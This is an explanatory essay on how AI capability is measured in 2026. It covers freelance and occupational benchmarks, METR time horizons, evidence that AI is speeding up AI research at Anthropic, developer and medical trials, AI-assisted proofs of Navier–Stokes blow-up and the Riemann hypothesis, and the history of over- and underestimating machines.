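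In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. By July 2026 the best result was 16.1 per cent, or about 39 projects. In the first round, 45.6 per cent of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete. The index gives no credit for partly finished work, even if a freelancer could complete it in an hour. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, where human freelancers may have their biggest advantage.

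Results are much more favourable on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other people in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0 per cent.

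| | Epoch's tasks | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 11 regular tasks at one institute | 240 completed freelance projects | Tasks from 44 occupations |
| Judges | Epoch's staff | Trained evaluators | Experienced members of the occupation |
| What the score counts | Requirements met | Projects a client would accept | Comparisons won or tied |
| Result for a leading system | 65% (October 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) | 83.0% (March 2026) |

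The three percentages measure different things. If GDPval's judges compared two equally good professionals and called a tie one time in ten, each would score 55 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent on GDPval can therefore be as good as the professionals it competes with. On the Remote Labor Index, the same score would mean that clients turned down nearly half of the work, and on Epoch's tasks it could mean that the system finished none of them.

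The tasks also differ. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, spreadsheet or slides, and the instructions contain nearly everything the worker needs. Many of the freelance projects produce a video, sound recording or 3D model, so an agent has to use specialised software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Epoch's tasks produce more ordinary files, but the agent has to find much of the background information itself.

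A system's average score also depends on the mix of fields tested. Two of the broadest tests, the agent benchmarks GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, select fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of the best models should instead concentrate on fields where those models will have the most impact. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and they deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering.

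Both ways of choosing fields are reasonable. A labour ministry that wants to know how much of the country's work AI could do needs something like GDPval or Agents' Last Exam. A chip designer deciding whether to pay for the most expensive model would learn more from GDPx. A system could improve on one kind of test while hardly changing on the other, and none of these averages shows how well it would do in a particular job.

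### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizons replace the percentage with a length of time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the method because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. It works in three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
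3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which relates its chance of success to the human time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve as logistic, the same S shape that the ECI uses. In outline,

P(success) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent.

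An agent with a horizon of 10 hours and a *β* of 0.6 should complete about 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 65 per cent of five-hour tasks and 35 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. So a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do a day's work. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

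The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

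*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the new estimate of 27 hours could really be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The doubling time wouldn't be affected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow.

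But a steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Work that is hard to check

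METR also tried tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These descriptions are somewhat inconsistent, but they suggest that the models have improved a lot and still aren't much help with this task. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

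Training methods probably explain part of this difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check success quickly, as it can with a program or a mathematical answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

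Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, a job he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. This is one professor's anecdote, and he admits that he may not have specified what he wanted. Still, it resembles the failures at Epoch, where the model could have drawn a simpler chart if someone had pointed out that the first one was cluttered.

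OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show how much shorter task horizons can be outside a benchmark. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help.

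| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two October bands gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours in METR's update. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for customers.

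Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records discredit forecasts based on time horizons. He used ECI scores to estimate the time horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models at 80 per cent success. His estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting ECI scores into time horizons, because METR didn't measure these 80 per cent horizons directly.

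Differences in how well people know a project may also explain part of the gap. Bloom and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's human times mostly come from people who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher usually knows the project well. The same work could therefore count as a ten-hour task for METR and a one-hour task for OpenAI. The one-hour figure matters more to an employer whose alternative to the agent is an experienced colleague.

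Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. If 15 per cent are, an agent must complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. OpenAI's figures don't show how often a person would have succeeded, so we can't tell from them how far agents are behind people. But they are good evidence that a company can't leave agents alone with a day's research just because they have a 27-hour horizon.

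### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Even agents that often need help may speed up the people who use them. For AI developers, the most important outcome is how fast their models improve. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of this at Anthropic, after its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company interviewing employees and examining internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation, in which scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave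 between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

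The public part of the argument depends on the index. Nobody has shown that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, so a doubling in points per year may not mean that research is moving twice as fast. The argument also depends on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could instead see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

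The question matters for safety because Anthropic has promised to watch for a dramatic speedup in research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

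AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If coding takes 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes it five times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.47 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. To double the speed of research, AI has to speed up at least half the work.

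The two companies may also really differ, or they may have measured different things. Google's account has since become less clear. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both assessments compare a company with its past, but each company also bought more computers and hired more people over that period, so it is hard to say how fast it would have progressed without AI.

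An experiment can avoid that problem by assigning tools at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that a better model can save a lot of time on a task with a clear measure of success, but it tested only one such task. Because both groups had AI, it doesn't show how much faster either was than people working without AI.

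### Software developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared programmers' work with and without access to AI. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI.

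The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools. They had expected to take 24 per cent less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20 per cent less, so they overestimated the tools' help even after weeks of using them. The trial couldn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, because these programmers knew their projects better than most programmers know theirs, and the tools were those of early 2025.

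METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do speed developers up, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

Suppose a developer's tasks each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to four hours but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 30 per cent. If the developer keeps three-quarters of the tasks that AI would speed up out of a trial, only a fifth of the remaining tasks will benefit, and the measured saving will be 12 per cent. The trial would give an unbiased estimate for the tasks it included but would underestimate how much time AI saves in the developer's ordinary work.

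Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Someone who used to do three four-hour tasks in a row might start all three with agents and finish them together after six hours. Each task would take two hours longer, but all three would be done in half the time.

We can be fairly confident that AI now helps these experienced developers, whom it used to slow down. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and so is its value to an employer, because a tool can save an employee a lot of time and still cost more than that time is worth. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.

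### Doctors, patients and chatbots

In medicine, some of the best results for AI come from systems working alone. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

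This is a fairer comparison than a multiple-choice exam, because the system had to decide what to find out. The emergency cases are more relevant to everyday medicine, since journals choose cases partly because they are unusual. A generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so the 36 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a hospital would diagnose them correctly. Simulated patients also can't become frightened, give a misleading answer or miss a test. The study is strong evidence that the system can choose questions and interpret the answers better than generalists working alone, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic.

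*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford that tested what happens when members of the public ask language models medical questions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

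| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with language models did no better than the control group on either question. Many of them left out symptoms that the model needed. Others received several suggestions, including a correct one, but didn't choose it.

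Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a patient mentions the important symptoms 70 per cent of the time, the model then names the right condition 95 per cent of the time, and the patient accepts that suggestion 55 per cent of the time. Unless something else leads the patient to the answer, they will get it right only 37 per cent of the time, even though the model rarely makes a mistake.

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and its participants were acting out an illness instead of worrying about their own, so it can't show how well patients would do with the models of late 2026. It does show why improving the model's score alone might not help patients much, since raising the 95 per cent in the example to 100 would bring the total only to 38.5 per cent.

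MAI-DxO asks its own questions, which might bring out many of the symptoms people forget to mention. The Microsoft study couldn't test this because its simulated cases already contained the answers to those questions. It also had no patients who had to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. A trial comparing real patients who use the system with patients who see a doctor could measure how much of its lead over doctors remains.

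## Which has the record shown more often, overestimated machines or underestimated ones?

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would obviously do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software has since become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in radiology. Radiologists also advise on which scan to order, compare new scans with earlier ones and discuss them with surgeons. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

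The table lists some other well-known predictions. The first four expected too much of machines, and the last four expected too little.

| Year | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | A computer will be world chess champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a person can within twenty years | They couldn't in 1985 and still can't |
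| 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It didn't |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | There were none |
| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| 2021 | Professional forecasters | The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, will be about 13% in June 2022 | It was about 50% |
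| 2022 | Yann LeCun | A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year |
| 2022 | Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records | There is a 2.3% chance that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 |

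Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important theorem by 1967. That was about thirty years too early if we count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996, and nearly sixty if we count only the results of 2026. His third forecast for 1967, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, still hasn't come true.

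Dreyfus had written only that the chess programs of his time played badly, and he complained in print that he had never ruled out a computer that could play chess. People often count him among those who underestimated chess computers anyway, because he lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. He was also right to doubt Simon's date, as was David Levy, a Scottish chess master who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years and won the bet in 1978.

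Most of the overestimates in the table concern whole jobs or driving on public roads, and most of the underestimates concern games, exams and other tasks with definite answers. The exception is Simon's chess forecast, which overestimated machines at a game.

### The mathematics of 2026

The most striking recent underestimates are in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. One of the other six is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite speeds in a finite time. Another is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size can't stray far from its expected value.

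| Result | People's part | AI's part | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth outside force, 8 September | OpenAI's mathematicians directed the work, using an approach that two other mathematicians had developed | 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model | 166 pages, and code that a computer can check |
| Euler blow-up (a fluid without friction) with no outside force, 20 November | Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Heavy assistance | A readable paper and checkable code |
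| Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Heavy assistance | A rough paper and checkable code |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Alpöge | A version of Claude inside Anthropic | Checkable code only |

OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce their claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof yet by an AI model, if it held up to further scrutiny. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the computing cost at least $15 million and doubted that anyone had yet read and understood the whole paper.

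The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that they build a flow in stages by adding small, rapidly varying waves. The existing flow amplifies each new wave until the wave takes over, just in time for the next stage. Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Buckmaster, of New York University, had been extending this approach with significant help from AI and spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form. They released their results on related equations in September, earlier than planned. Buckmaster's account of events differs substantially from OpenAI's.

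All four proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October paper that found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written one. The theorem is proved either way, but readers can't assume that the computer checked the 166-page written argument.

The November proof for Navier–Stokes used a different method. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had expected that a strategy like this might work.

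### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis.

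*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. Alpöge set Claude to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler problem, and he found the right setting to try them again. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step. In the 1960s, Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, for curves instead of whole numbers, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes of length *X*, the chain has about √*X* links. Alpöge's timeline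 runs from 6 October to 16 November, and he admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but he also argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI couldn't have done it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He may be right, since nobody has reported Claude proving the hypothesis alone. But such guidance isn't always necessary. Torres notes that most of the 377 other results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Alpöge's guidance also can't explain the success by itself, because exceptional mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for generations without a proof. Crediting Claude alone overestimates what it has shown it can do, but treating it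 as Alpöge's calculator underestimates it by more.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, the expected date was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent and added that anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated.

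The evening before an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Some people may since have begun to overestimate AI. Bettors had given P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, a 5 per cent chance of being settled before 2028. Within a week of the Riemann proof they gave it more than 50 per cent, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

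### Changing the test after a machine passes it

According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines gain an ability people thought uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical one. Aaronson makes the same charge, describing a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that of course AI can do the latest thing and ask to be woken when it does the next. He suggests asking what people would have said twenty years ago if they had seen today's news. The definition of artificial general intelligence can also affect contracts. Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it, because some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has done so.

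The usual reply is that the machine's success revealed a fault in the test, and for chess this is correct. Hofstadter had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second.

A test is evidence of an ability to the extent that

P(pass | has the ability) / P(pass | lacks the ability)

is greater than 1. Suppose someone in 1979 thought that a generally intelligent program would have a 50 per cent chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one only a 1 per cent chance. A win would then have favoured general intelligence by 50 to 1. After learning how Deep Blue worked, they should have raised the 1 per cent to perhaps 50, which makes the ratio 1 and the win worthless as evidence.

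A critic who drops a test is claiming that the lower probability was wrong, and needs a reason other than that a machine passed. The best reason is a related task that people who pass the test can do and the machine can't. If the machine can also do the related tasks and the critic still drops the test, the critic has changed the definition. Critics are more convincing if they name the related tasks before anyone tries them, or if their new standard doesn't exclude people whom everyone considers intelligent.

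By this criterion, people were right to drop chess as a test of intelligence, since Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or hold a conversation. The five-minute Turing test is a mixed case. Judges took ELIZA for a human about as often as GPT-4o, so the test clearly has faults, but the models that pass it can also translate, summarise and explain jokes, as a human who passed it could.

The Riemann proof has already produced a new dispute of this kind. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs haven't. They can point to the related task of explaining the proof. A person who had proved the hypothesis could do that, but Maier reported that in late November nobody could explain this proof from beginning to end. A version in ordinary prose ran to about 60,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports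 in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had first put it at more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

Philosophers raised similar doubts when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, so De Toffoli and Duede's standard was not simply invented to exclude AI. But the Euler proof, which relied heavily on AI and came out on the same day, is readable, so it can meet the standard. Finding a correct argument that everyone had missed since 1859 is a remarkable ability, whether or not we call the result a proof. De Toffoli and Duede give a good reason to want more from mathematics, but not to lower an estimate of what AI can do.

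Williams raises a different doubt, that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The objection is legitimate by the same criterion, because anyone can test it, and the failures on Epoch's office tasks give it some support. However, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It would therefore be unfair to suggest that AI had merely solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it.

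### Why people misjudge machines

ELIZA looked for keywords and turned them into replies. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family. Weizenbaum wrote that even brief use of such a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because a person who wrote the same words would have it.

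One answer can give people a wrong impression of how a machine will do on other tasks. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise. Participants saw how someone had answered one question and judged whether they would get another right. These judgements followed consistent patterns, but language models' performance often didn't fit them. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had led people to trust them on too many others.

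Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people also assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine, a mistake closely related to anthropocentric bias. They therefore underestimate what else a model can do when it fails an easy task, such as counting the letters in a word, and overestimate it when it succeeds at a hard one, such as solving an Olympiad problem.

Academic papers can more consistently lead readers to underestimate AI, because many of them test old models. In an audit called *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 studies published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each study with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

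The median study's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, most of the papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Either researchers who report dates also use newer models, or the estimated dates exaggerate the lag.

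The papers' wording makes the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent state whether the reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may not realise that the study used a small, cheap model that had to answer without working through the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. But readers who assume an old result describes current AI are more likely to underestimate AI than to overestimate it.

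### Are the remembered predictions a fair sample?

People mostly remember bold predictions that failed, made by someone already famous. Suppose 100 forecasts overestimated machines by expecting an achievement too early, and another 100 underestimated them by expecting it too late. If people remember 20 of the overestimates and 5 of the underestimates, they will conclude that overestimates are four times as common.

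Nobody can confirm that a machine will *never* do something, so every such claim that events have settled was also an underestimate. Forecasts with distant dates have a similar problem. If Metaculus had predicted ten achievements for 2035 and one of them had happened by December 2026, the only settled forecast would be an underestimate, even if the other nine later proved far too optimistic. This is a reason to be careful with the Riemann forecasts for 2035 and 2050, which we can score now only because the proof came early.

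Systematic collections of forecasts give fairer evidence. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The older predictions overestimated machines, but many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

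Forecasting tournaments are better still, because the organisers choose the questions and deadlines in advance and score every answer. The MATH forecast in the table was one of four that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. AI did much better than expected on MATH and on a test of general knowledge, slightly better at recognising actions in videos, and slightly worse at resisting images designed to fool it. The Olympiad forecast came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI specialists in that tournament were also too cautious, giving a gold medal an 8.6 per cent chance.

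The institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly. Williams reports that its superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026. One such miss proves little, since one in ten events with a 10 per cent chance should happen. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but a single burst of progress in mathematical reasoning could have caused most of them, so they count for less than independent misses would.

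Systematic forecasts since 2021 have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, at least on benchmarks and mathematics. Forecasters have had far less practice predicting how well AI can do paid work. Measures of this, such as the Remote Labor Index, are little more than a year old, and scores on that index have risen quickly. For predictions about AI replacing whole occupations or driving on public roads, most of the evidence is still a few famous examples, such as Hinton's and Musk's.
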